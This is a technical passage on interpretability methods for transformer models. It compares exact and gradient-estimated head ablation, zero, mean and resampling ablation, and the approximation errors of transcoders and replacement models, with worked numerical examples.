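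This is weak evidence that the methods are interchangeable. Aoyama and Wilcox measured the fit to reading times over whole texts, which may depend little on whether one head influences another. When they correlated the effect of each ablation with how specialised the head was, none of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and two methods can easily agree when neither detects much of an effect. On a copying task, the induction mechanism gives good reason to expect the methods to disagree.

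### What a gradient estimate misses

Exact ablation needs a separate run for every head. For GPT-2 small that means 145 forward passes per prompt, one normal and 144 ablated. Ablating each head at each position of a 15-token prompt would take 2,160 ablated runs. Starting each run at the ablated layer saves about half the work, since the earlier layers' outputs don't change.

Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to test every head by ablation rises as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with $N$ parameters, because larger models take more compute per run and have more heads to ablate. A model ten times as large would then need about 21 times as much compute. They ran each ablation on 10,000 examples at every saved stage of training, but only for their small models, not for the larger ones, which go up to 13 billion parameters.

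Attribution patching replaces all these runs with the gradient formula from the start of the report, a first-order estimate that multiplies the change in the head output, $a - z$, by the slope of the measure at the normal value. One forward and one backward pass cover all heads. Resampling ablation needs one more forward pass to obtain the replacement values. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the estimate with resampling takes about as much as four forward passes, however many heads and positions there are.

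The estimate is accurate if the measure changes linearly between the normal value and the replacement. It can be far too small when a softmax is saturated. Suppose a later head chooses between two tokens and scores the right one higher by 10, which gives that token a weight of 0.99995. An earlier head contributes 12 points to this score gap, so ablating it changes the gap to −2 and the weight to 0.12. If the logit difference includes five times this weight, the exact effect is a loss of 4.40. But the slope of the softmax at a gap of 10 is only about 0.000045, so the estimated loss is $5 \times 12 \times 0.000045$, or about 0.003.

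An MLP neuron can cause the same problem. A ReLU, a common activation function, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Suppose a neuron's input is −1 because a head contributes −3 to it. Ablating the head raises the input to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function called GELU, which has a slightly negative slope at −1. With GELU, the exact change is about +2.1, while the estimate is −0.25, which has the wrong sign.

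AtP* (2024), a method by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, corrects some of these failures. For interventions on a head's query or key, AtP* recomputes that head's softmax and uses the gradient only for what follows. In the softmax example, this would help with replacing the later head's query but not with ablating the earlier head, because the estimate would still rely on the gradient through the flat part of the later head's softmax.

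AtP* also addresses cancellation. If a head has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.9, a small error in either estimate can make the total look like zero or reverse its sign. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. This makes it less likely to overlook an important head. The averaged score has no sign, so it can't replace the measured effect of an ablation, though it is useful for choosing which heads to test.

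In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copy the weights of one component at a time from the trained version into the base model and measure how far this restores an internal signal linked to following instructions. Heads are few enough for them to test each one exactly. MLP neurons are too numerous, so they rank the neurons with a gradient estimate and test only the highest-ranked candidates exactly. Their intervention changes weights instead of activations, but the same trade-off between exactness and the number of components tested applies to head outputs.

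If we exactly ablate only the heads that a gradient screen ranks highest, we will find heads it ranked too high but miss important heads it ranked too low. We would miss the earlier head in the softmax example, because its estimated effect of 0.003 would keep it off the list. Exactly ablating a random sample of low-ranked heads would give some idea of how many important ones the screen has missed.

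### Why zero is not a neutral value

An exact run needs a value for $a$. The effect of setting $a$ to zero, which seems the natural choice for a removed head, depends on how the model's weights happen to split the layer's output between the head and the layer's bias.

The value bias $b_{V,h}$ in GPT-2 is an example. As the description of TransformerLens' compatibility mode showed, it is a constant part of the head output, and one can move it into the bias of the whole layer. The new output bias is then

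$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_{V,h}\,W_{O,h},$$

and the layer will give the same output for every input.

Zeroing the head, however, no longer removes the constant. The ablated layer output is $y - z_h W_{O,h}$ in the original version and $y - z_h W_{O,h} + b_{V,h}W_{O,h}$ in the rewritten one. In the earlier two-head example, head 1 outputs 2 and its row of the output projection is (1, 1). If 1.5 of that 2 came from a value bias, zeroing the head would change the layer's output from (−1, 8) to (−3, 6) in the original version, but only to (−1.5, 7.5) in the rewritten one.

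For any constant vector $c$, subtracting $c$ from the head's value bias and adding $c\,W_{O,h}$ to the output bias leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Zeroing the head in the new version is then the same as setting the original head's output to $c$. If $c$ is the head's average output over all inputs and positions, zero ablation in the new version is mean ablation in the original. The effect of zeroing a head therefore depends on which of many sets of weights with the same input–output behaviour the researcher has loaded.

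Mean and resampling ablation don't depend on this choice, because $c$ cancels when one subtracts the normal value from the replacement.

Whether TransformerLens moves the value biases by default depends on the version. Version 3.0 keeps the original Hugging Face weights when it loads a model, so zeroing a head means zeroing its original output. Compatibility mode moves the biases because it turns on the `fold_value_biases` setting by default. According to the migration guide, this setting was part of the call that loads a model in version 2. According to the README, compatibility mode gives numbers equivalent to those of the older model class, which implies that the older version also moved the biases by default.

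A zero-ablation script can therefore give different results after an upgrade from version 2 to version 3, even though both versions load the same model and both runs are exact. Reporting the library version and the weight-processing settings lets others reproduce the result. Llama and Mistral models have no value biases, so the value-bias setting doesn't affect them.

Both versions of zero ablation are exact, so exactness can't show which one tests the head better. It ensures only that the model's response to the inserted value is correct. Li and Janson treat the choice of that value separately from the requirement to change nothing but the component. They hold that an ablation should also use a value that carries no information about the input, and that the ablated model should perform as well as it can without that information.

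Olsson and colleagues describe how zeroing a head might shift the inputs of neurons in a later MLP enough to stop them from working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role in the task. The head might have supplied little more than a constant that those neurons learned to rely on in training. An exact ablation would measure the damage correctly, but the damage would come from losing the constant and would not be evidence that the head passed on any information about the prompt.

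## The approximation error of learned replacements

Exact ablation removes whole heads because heads are the units that the architecture provides. However, a single head or MLP neuron can take part in several unrelated computations, so many researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model with units that are easier to interpret. If this network replaces part of the model while a researcher ablates a head, the result is only an approximation. The error depends on how well the network imitates the original after the ablation, when later layers may receive inputs unlike any in the network's training data.

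### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one position, and reconstructs it as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. Each vector in the list is a feature, which is ideally active for one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital".

A transcoder has the same structure but a different target, because it takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by

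$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x W_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad T(x) = a(x)\,W_{dec} + b_{dec},$$

where $a(x)$ lists how active each feature is. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - T(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a(x)\|_1 .$$

The first term measures the approximation error, and the second keeps most features inactive on any given token. In an SAE, the first term compares the reconstruction with the SAE's own input, so an SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder describes what an MLP computes from it.

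In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the MLP in layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from all layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} a^{k}\, W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}.$$

This is useful when several consecutive layers strengthen the same feature, because one CLT feature can then replace a chain of ordinary transcoder features.

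None of these networks replaces an attention head. A researcher can still put a hook on the original head and set its output to any value, but if transcoders have replaced the MLPs, they now respond to the altered residual stream in the MLPs' place. (Some ablations use a trained constant as the inserted value. This doesn't make the run approximate, because the rest of the model is still the original.)

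The usual test of a transcoder is to swap it in for the MLP it was trained to imitate and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting ordinary text. Dunefsky and colleagues ran this test on three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active features. This test measures the transcoder's error on normal inputs, but an ablation also depends on its error on inputs that are missing one head's contribution.

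### The replacement model and its error nodes

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all of a model's MLPs at once. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their replacement model uses the CLT's prediction in place of every MLP output and runs the original attention layers as usual.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test set was hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

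An error of around a tenth at each layer can add up and change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues built a second version, the local replacement model, for studying one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction. The local replacement model adds this difference back as a constant, called an error node. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. Its logits on that prompt then match the original model's exactly.

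The match follows from the construction, so it would hold even for a very poor CLT. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

Freezing these values makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation can't be traced back past them. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens through features, compared with 37% when using ordinary per-layer transcoders. The rest began at error nodes. For a prompt that hid a request for malware in scrambled text, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the graph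 couldn't show why the model refused.

Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out why the model attends where it does. In one prompt, "Aunt Sally" appears early and the text ends with "Aunt", so the model predicts "Sally". The graph for Haiku has edges from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ablating a head in the local replacement model would likewise leave out the head's effect on where later heads attend, as in the pattern-preserving ablation described earlier. This gap would remain even if the CLT imitated every MLP perfectly.

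### How the error enters a measured effect

Let $f$ be the original MLP and $g$ its replacement, and write $g(x) = f(x) + e(x)$, so that $e(x)$ is the replacement's error on input $x$. (For an SAE, $f$ simply returns its input.) Let $x$ be the MLP's input in the normal run and $x'$ its input after a head has been ablated. In the original model, the ablation changes the MLP's output by $f(x') - f(x)$. In the replacement, the change is

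$$g(x') - g(x) = \big[f(x') - f(x)\big] + \big[e(x') - e(x)\big].$$

The measured change is off by $e(x') - e(x)$, where $e(x)$ is the replacement's error on the normal input and $e(x')$ is its error on the input after ablation. Even a large error cancels if the ablation doesn't change it, but a replacement with no error on normal inputs can still give a badly wrong measurement if its error on ablated inputs is large.

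An error node adds the constant $-e(x)$ to the replacement's output. In the normal run this gives $g(x) - e(x) = f(x)$, which is correct. In the ablated run it gives

$$g(x') - e(x) = f(x') + e(x') - e(x).$$

The measured change is therefore off by the same amount as before. The error node makes the normal run exact by moving the whole discrepancy into the ablated run. If the replacement is perfect at $x'$ but not at $x$, the error node makes the ablated run less accurate.

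Suppose an MLP computes the absolute value $|u|$ of a single input $u$. It can do this with two ReLU neurons, because $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$. A head writes 3 into the residual stream and everything else writes −1, so $u = 2$ and the output is 2. If $u$ was never negative in the transcoder's training data, the transcoder could learn just $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, which fits those data perfectly with a single feature.

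| Intervention | Head writes | $u$ | Original output | Replacement output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Resampling, if the other input gives −2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Zeroing the head lowers the original output by 1 and the replacement's output by 2. The error node doesn't correct this, because $e(2) = 0$. With the resampled value, even the sign is wrong, since the original output rises by 1 while the replacement's falls by 2. Mean ablation gives the correct answer here because the average keeps $u$ positive. In general, an unusual inserted value is more likely to take the replacement outside the range it was trained on.

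In a model with many replaced MLPs, each one receives an input that the earlier errors have already shifted. Leaving out attention and normalisation, write $x_\ell$ and $x'_\ell$ for the original residual stream at layer $\ell$ in the normal and ablated runs, and $\delta_\ell$ for the distance by which the replacement's ablated run has drifted from the original's. Then

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + \big[f_\ell(x'_\ell + \delta_\ell) - f_\ell(x'_\ell)\big] + \big[e_\ell(x'_\ell + \delta_\ell) - e_\ell(x_\ell)\big].$$

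The last bracket is the error that the current layer adds. The other terms carry forward the error from earlier layers, which the current layer's MLP may shrink or amplify.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this drift in the 18-layer model. They made the same change at one token position in the original model and in the local replacement model, holding attention patterns fixed in both, and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, rescaling one of the changes cannot bring this error below $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the changes seem to differ mostly in direction and very little in size.

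Further on, the agreement became much worse, and the sizes diverged more than the directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model divides a larger residual stream by a larger number, which limits its size. These errors matter for head ablation in particular because a head's total effect depends on all the MLPs after it. A head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, counting layers from zero, has seven MLPs after it.

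### Accurate outputs from a different mechanism

In the absolute-value example, the transcoder made errors because its training data contained only positive inputs. More varied data would fix that, but a transcoder can also make errors even when its training data cover the whole range of inputs.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list of positive and negative numbers. By default, the transcoders found the right solution, with one feature for each sign of each number. Olah then made one particular input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detected this whole input and produced the whole output for it. The sparsity penalty favours this, since it is lower for one active feature than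 for three. The original layer has no such feature and processes each number separately.

An ablation would expose the difference. Write $p$ for the repeated input. The extra feature contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Suppose a head supplies part of the first 1, and ablating it lowers that number slightly, by $\varepsilon$. In the original layer, only the first output falls, by $\varepsilon$. If the extra feature is the only active one in the transcoder, all three outputs fall, each by $\lambda\varepsilon$. The ablation would make the head appear to influence two outputs that don't depend on it.

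To fix this, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. In the toy model, this removed the extra feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, where features share neurons, which blurs the Jacobian.

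However, matching slopes would not help in the absolute-value example, because $|u|$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ have the same values and the same slope of 1 on positive data. Gradient estimates can fail for the same reason.

A CLT can also miss part of a head's effect, because a feature in an early layer can contribute directly to the output of a later MLP. Suppose the residual stream at some position holds the number $x$, and a head in layer 2 adds a number $h$ that equals $x$ on all the training data. The MLP in layer 2 then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + h - 3)$. A CLT feature in layer 1 can produce the same result by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 3)$ before the head runs. With $x = h = 2$, both give 1. After the head is zeroed, the original MLP gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 3) = 0$, but the CLT still gives 1, so it misses the part of the head's effect that passes through this MLP.

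The training penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use can favour such shortcuts. It grows with the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. For two perpendicular or separately stored vectors of length 1, that combined length is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, whereas two separate features of the same strength would together count as 2. If layer 1 needs a feature of this kind anyway, letting it write to layer 2 as well adds less to the penalty than activating a second feature.

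It is hard to tell how often this happens in real models because nobody knows their true mechanisms. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features across the layers, which also interacted with Denmark features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works through these interactions, the CLT's account is unfaithful.

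Two papers from October 2026 compare transcoders with more direct evidence about the parts of a model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared them with the model's own neurons. At each token they kept only an MLP's most active neurons, set the rest to zero, and applied a trained linear map to the result. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, this matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but it reconstructed the MLP output considerably less accurately. So a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions, even without any ablation. The comparison of predictions somewhat favours the neurons, because training the linear map involved KL divergence directly and the standard transcoder loss does not.

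Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely matched single neurons, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. This suggests that many transcoders respond differently from the MLP even to small changes in its input, though given Olah's point about blurring, it doesn't mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong. The test covers only small changes, not full interventions. In a preliminary look at two CLTs, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were also the ones that matched neurons least.

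Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model with known parts so that they could compare these with the parts a replacement learns. The model has five layers and writes simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, so its output is a sum of eight known vectors. They gave a transcoder the same number of features and allowed only eight to be active at a time.

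The transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output with a normalised error of 0.01. Yet the average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest one the transcoder had learned was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. For an SAE, the average was 0.465. These averages count rare neurons as much as common ones, so the vectors that matter most to the output may have closer matches. Even so, the transcoder achieved an error of 1% while learning vectors rather different from those in the model.

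### The case for smaller units

The errors of learned replacements don't prove that heads are the right units to study. Ameisen and colleagues moved away from heads and whole MLPs because these large components play many unrelated roles across different texts. Ablating a head removes all of its roles at once. For example, some of the numbers in a head's output might carry information about a name and others about grammar. Ablating the head with a hook measures the exact effect of losing both, but not the effect of losing the name alone.

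Learned features can sometimes make that separation. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Neurons are also smaller than heads, and a hook can ablate them exactly, but they don't always offer the same detail as learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for the best neuron.

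The opposite problem is that one function may be spread over several heads, so none of them looks important when ablated alone. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for evidence of such sharing in an 18-layer model. They trained multi-token transcoders, which predict an attention layer's output using features that can move between positions. Each feature moves according to its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns.

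Jermyn and colleagues then restricted every feature to a single head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked words with no apparent connection. They took this as moderate evidence that functions are spread over heads. Some of the gap may arise simply because a transcoder that can mix patterns freely has more ways to fit the data.

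The sharing may also extend across layers. One SAE trained on the combined value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as separate SAEs for the two layers to reach the same error. Ablating only the heads in layer 4 might therefore leave much of the same information available through layer 10.

Multi-token transcoders take their attention patterns from the original heads, so they can't explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried to replace the whole attention layer with one that had many more, simpler heads. A few of these heads were interpretable, but training was difficult and the results were messy. They then turned to a method that encodes a head's queries and keys as two lists of features, where each query feature interacts only with the key feature at the same position in the other list. Adding up the resulting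 scores and applying a softmax should reproduce the head's attention pattern. They describe all of this as work in progress.

If one of these methods succeeds, researchers could remove a single function from several heads without changing the heads' other functions. But if the learned attention layer replaced the original during the run, the approximation error would affect the heads as well as the MLPs.

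### Checking a claim in the original model

A learned replacement can suggest which parts matter despite its errors, because researchers can test the suggestion in the original model. In their survey of methods for finding features, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve the strongest claims about a feature for studies that intervene on it and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

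Ameisen and colleagues test their attribution graphs with an intervention of this kind. They first run the original model and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the activation $a_s$ of the feature they want to test. Next they choose a range of layers and multiply the feature's activation by some factor $M$, which changes the MLP output of each layer $\ell$ in the range to

$$y'^{\,\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{dec}^{s \to \ell}.$$

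Then they insert these outputs into the original model and run the layers after the range. The MLPs in those layers are the original ones, so they add no approximation error. The CLT determines only the values to insert, as the choice of zero or a mean does in head ablation.

One test used the sum 36 + 59, which Haiku normally gets right. The graph contained features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, both leading to features for a sum ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still correct, but the last digit was that of 9 + 9. This fits the graph, which separates the last digit from the rough size of the sum. But reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would predict.

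Such tests are less demanding than they may appear. With attention patterns fixed, an edge from one feature directly to another is almost certain to pass, because the graph and the test both calculate it from the same vectors. A harder test is whether the effect then reaches further features and the output as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to use a negative $M$ because setting a feature to zero changed the answer too little. Setting $M = -1$ subtracts the feature's contribution twice, so the result shows the direction of its influence better than how much the model normally relies on it.

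In a broader check on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The agreement was fairly good, with a rank correlation of 0.72. A graph of this quality is useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace the measurements.

The same approach works for a claim about a head. An edge in the graph sums every route between two features, including the routes through heads. Each head contributes its attention weight times its effect on the vector it moves. One can therefore split an edge by head to see which heads account for most of it, then ablate those heads in the original model with a hook before the output projection.

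If the measured effect differs from the one in the local replacement model, a second exact run can help explain why. This run ablates the same head in the original model and inserts the same value, but holds the later attention patterns and normalisation at their unablated values, as the local replacement model does. The second run then differs from the local replacement model only in the MLPs, so any disagreement between their results is approximation error. The difference between the second run and the ordinary ablation comes from freezing attention and normalisation, so a better transcoder would not reduce it.

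## Zero, mean and resampling ablation compared

Zero, mean and resampling ablation each remove a different part of a head's normal contribution, so exact ablation of the same head on the same prompts can have very different effects depending on the method.

### What each method removes

Let $z_{h,i}(x)$ be the output of head $h$ at position $i$ on prompt $x$, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the reference set, the collection of prompts that supplies the replacement values. The three methods set the head's output at position $i$ to

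$$\text{zero: } C_i = 0,$$
$$\text{mean: } C_i = \mu_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[z_{h,i}(x')\big],$$
$$\text{resampling: } C_i = z_{h,i}(x'), \quad x' \sim \mathcal{D}.$$

In resampling ablation, the researcher picks the donor prompt $x'$ at random, regardless of $x$.

*Thinking Sparks!* explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting the head output into two parts:

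$$z_{h,i}(x) = \mu_{h,i} + \delta_{h,i}(x).$$

The first part is the average, which is the same for every prompt. The second is the deviation from that average, and only this part can carry information about the current prompt. Subtracting the normal output from each replacement shows what changes:

| Method | Change to the head output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $-\mu - \delta(x)$ | How well does the model do if the head adds nothing? |
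| Mean | $-\delta(x)$ | How well does it do if the head adds the same vector whatever the prompt? |
| Resampling | $\delta(x') - \delta(x)$ | How well does it do if the head responds to a different prompt? |

A large effect under zero ablation can come from losing the head's average output, losing its information about the prompt, or both. The average includes any value bias, so the result can depend on how the software stores the weights.

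Resampling also differs from patching in activations from a chosen counterfactual, such as the same sentence with one name changed. Li and Janson list the two as separate methods. Patching from a chosen counterfactual tests whether the head carries one particular difference between two prompts, while a randomly drawn prompt usually differs from the original in many ways at once.

### A head that adds 4 or 6 to a logit

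Suppose a head adds 4 to some logit on half of all prompts and 6 on the other half, and no later component responds to it. Its average contribution is 5, and its deviation is −1 or +1.

Zero ablation lowers the logit by 4 or 6, so the mean squared change is (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Mean ablation inserts 5, which raises or lowers the logit by 1, for a mean squared change of 1. With resampling, the donor gives the same value as the current prompt half the time, and the logit doesn't change. Otherwise the logit rises or falls by 2, so the mean squared change is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

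The same pattern holds whenever the score depends linearly on the head output. Write $s(x) = w \cdot z(x)$ for the head's contribution to the score, with average $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and take the reference prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts. Then

$$\text{zero: } \mathbb{E}\big[s(x)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + m^2,$$
$$\text{mean: } \mathbb{E}\big[(m - s(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2,$$
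$$\text{resampling: } \mathbb{E}\big[(s(x') - s(x))^2\big] = 2\sigma^2.$$

The last line follows because $s(x)$ and $s(x')$ are independent and have the same average and variance. In the example, the constant 5 contributes 25 of the 26 under zero ablation.

The factor of two between mean and resampling ablation is the same for every head, so for linear effects the two methods rank heads in the same order. Zero ablation can reverse that order. Compare the first head with another that adds −3 or +3 with equal chance:

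| Head adds | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 6 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| −3 or +3 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Zero ablation ranks the first head above the second. Mean and resampling ablation reverse that order, giving the higher rank to the head that passes much more information about the prompt to the rest of the model.

Most papers report an average drop in a score instead of a squared change. For linear effects, mean and resampling ablation then agree exactly, because on any prompt the average of $w \cdot z(x')$ over many donors is $w \cdot \mu$. This holds even for a logit difference such as the IOI task's, where $w$ changes with the prompt because the correct name changes. Any gap beyond chance between the two methods must therefore come from a nonlinearity, such as the softmax, the normalisation or the later layers.

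Ablating several heads at once can widen the gap between zero ablation and the other methods. Suppose five heads each independently add 4 or 6 to the same logit with equal probability. Their total has a mean of 25 and a variance of 5, so the mean squared change is 630 under zero ablation, 5 under mean ablation and 10 under resampling. The change under zero ablation is 126 times that under mean ablation, compared with 26 times for a single head. In a real model the averages of different heads may partly cancel, but where they don't, the error from removing those averages grows faster with the number of heads than the error from removing the variation across inputs.

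When resampling several heads, the researcher can take all the replacement outputs from one donor prompt or use a separate donor for each head. If two heads always add the same amount as each other, either 4 or 6 with equal probability, their normal total is 8 or 12. A shared donor also gives 8 or 12. Separate donors give 10 half the time, and mean ablation gives 10 every time, although the total is never 10 in a normal run.

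### Choosing the reference inputs

Mean and resampling ablation both depend on the reference set. If the head's average contribution on the reference prompts is $m_{\text{ref}}$ instead of $m$, the mean squared change under mean ablation becomes

$$\sigma^2 + (m - m_{\text{ref}})^2.$$

Suppose the head that adds 4 or 6 averages 5 on the task but only 1 on ordinary text. Using ordinary text as the reference set raises the mean squared change from 1 to 1 + 16 = 17. If the average on ordinary text were 0, mean ablation would have the same effect on this logit as zero ablation.

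The two reference sets test different claims, and neither is wrong in general. An average over IOI prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Ablating a head with this average tests whether the head helps to pick the right name. Ablating it with an average over ordinary text also removes what the head contributes to recognising the task.

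The reference prompts have to vary in the information the ablation is meant to remove. If John is the right answer in every reference prompt, the average output of a head that carries the answer will still encode John. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their IOI study by averaging over prompts with three different names, so no name was repeated and there was no indirect object to identify. Li and Janson call averaging over altered prompts like these counterfactual mean ablation, to distinguish it from averaging over the task's own prompts.

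A small reference set causes a further problem if it includes the prompt under test. With $n$ prompts in the set, the average contains $1/n$ of the prompt's own output, so mean ablation removes only $1 - 1/n$ of the deviation. In a batch of four, a quarter of the deviation remains. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 samples, which makes this effect negligible and reduces the sampling error in the average to about 0.7% of the output's standard deviation.

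### Averages at each token position

Li and Janson also computed a separate average for each token position. This matters because a head's output may vary greatly with position. Suppose a head outputs 10 at the last of ten positions and 0 at the other nine, on every prompt. Its output doesn't depend on the prompt, so mean ablation with an average for each position correctly changes nothing. A single average over all positions would be 1, and inserting it would lower the output at the last position by 9 and raise it by 1 everywhere else.

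A single average across positions removes differences between positions as well as between prompts. It is the right choice for testing whether a head passes on information about position, because separate averages for each position preserve that information. For testing most other claims about a head, it adds damage unrelated to the claim.

Using a separate average for each position works best when every prompt follows one template, so that position 4, for example, always holds the first name. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) recommends building prompts this way and choosing words that are single tokens, so that corresponding words stay aligned. In free text, position 200 might be the middle of an equation in one prompt and the start of a sentence in another, so averaging over the prompts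 blends unrelated outputs. Resampling has a similar problem, because the donor prompt's output at position 200 may come from a token with a different role.

The first position often needs separate treatment. In many models, every prompt starts with the same special token, and in a GPT-style model that position can attend only to itself. A head's output there is therefore the same on every prompt, so mean and resampling ablation leave it unchanged. Zero ablation would remove a constant that carries no information, and Li and Janson avoid this by zeroing only later positions.

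### Why resampling needs repeated draws

A single donor gives a noisy result. On a prompt where the example head normally adds 4, the donor's output is 4 or 6, so the logit either stays the same or rises by 2. The average change is 1, but no single draw produces it, and someone who drew a 4 might conclude that the head has no effect on this prompt. The standard error of an average over $R$ draws is $1/\sqrt{R}$ in this example, so 25 draws reduce it to 0.2.

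The number of donors needed depends on the claim. For an average over many prompts, one fresh donor per prompt can be enough, because the errors on different prompts tend to cancel. A claim about one particular prompt needs many donors for that prompt. Using the same donor for the whole test set is worse than either, since any peculiarity of that donor affects every result and adding more test prompts doesn't average it out.

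Repeated draws also make resampling the method that takes the most compute. With 20 donors per prompt, it needs 20 times as many ablated runs as zero or mean ablation. Collecting the donors' outputs adds little, because one normal run on a donor prompt gives the outputs of all the heads. Computing the averages for mean ablation also adds little, because it takes one pass over the reference set.

### Causal scrubbing and the case for resampling

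Much of the argument for resampling comes from causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022 in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The method tests hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it. Any such hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable, so causal scrubbing swaps those activations between inputs and checks whether the model behaves as before.

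Take the earlier of the two heads in the induction mechanism, and suppose that all it passes on is which token came just before. At the word "cat" in "the cat", the head's output should then be interchangeable with its output in any other text where the previous token is also "the". A researcher can make that swap and measure the loss. If the model gets worse, the head passes on something else that matters. (Induction in a small language model was in fact one of the two cases in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the online version of the work. The other was a model that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced.)

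Ordinary resampling ablation tests the simplest hypothesis, that nothing in the head's output matters, so the replacement output can come from any input. Resampling from selected inputs can also test whether only some of the information in the output matters. Zero and mean ablation can't do this, because they can't remove some of that information while keeping the rest.

One argument against zero and mean ablation is that they may insert values the head never produces. For example, a head might represent the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle centred at zero. The average of these points is the centre, which doesn't represent any day, so mean ablation is no better than zero ablation here. The later layers weren't trained on that value, and their response to it may be arbitrary. Resampling ablation always inserts one of the seven points.

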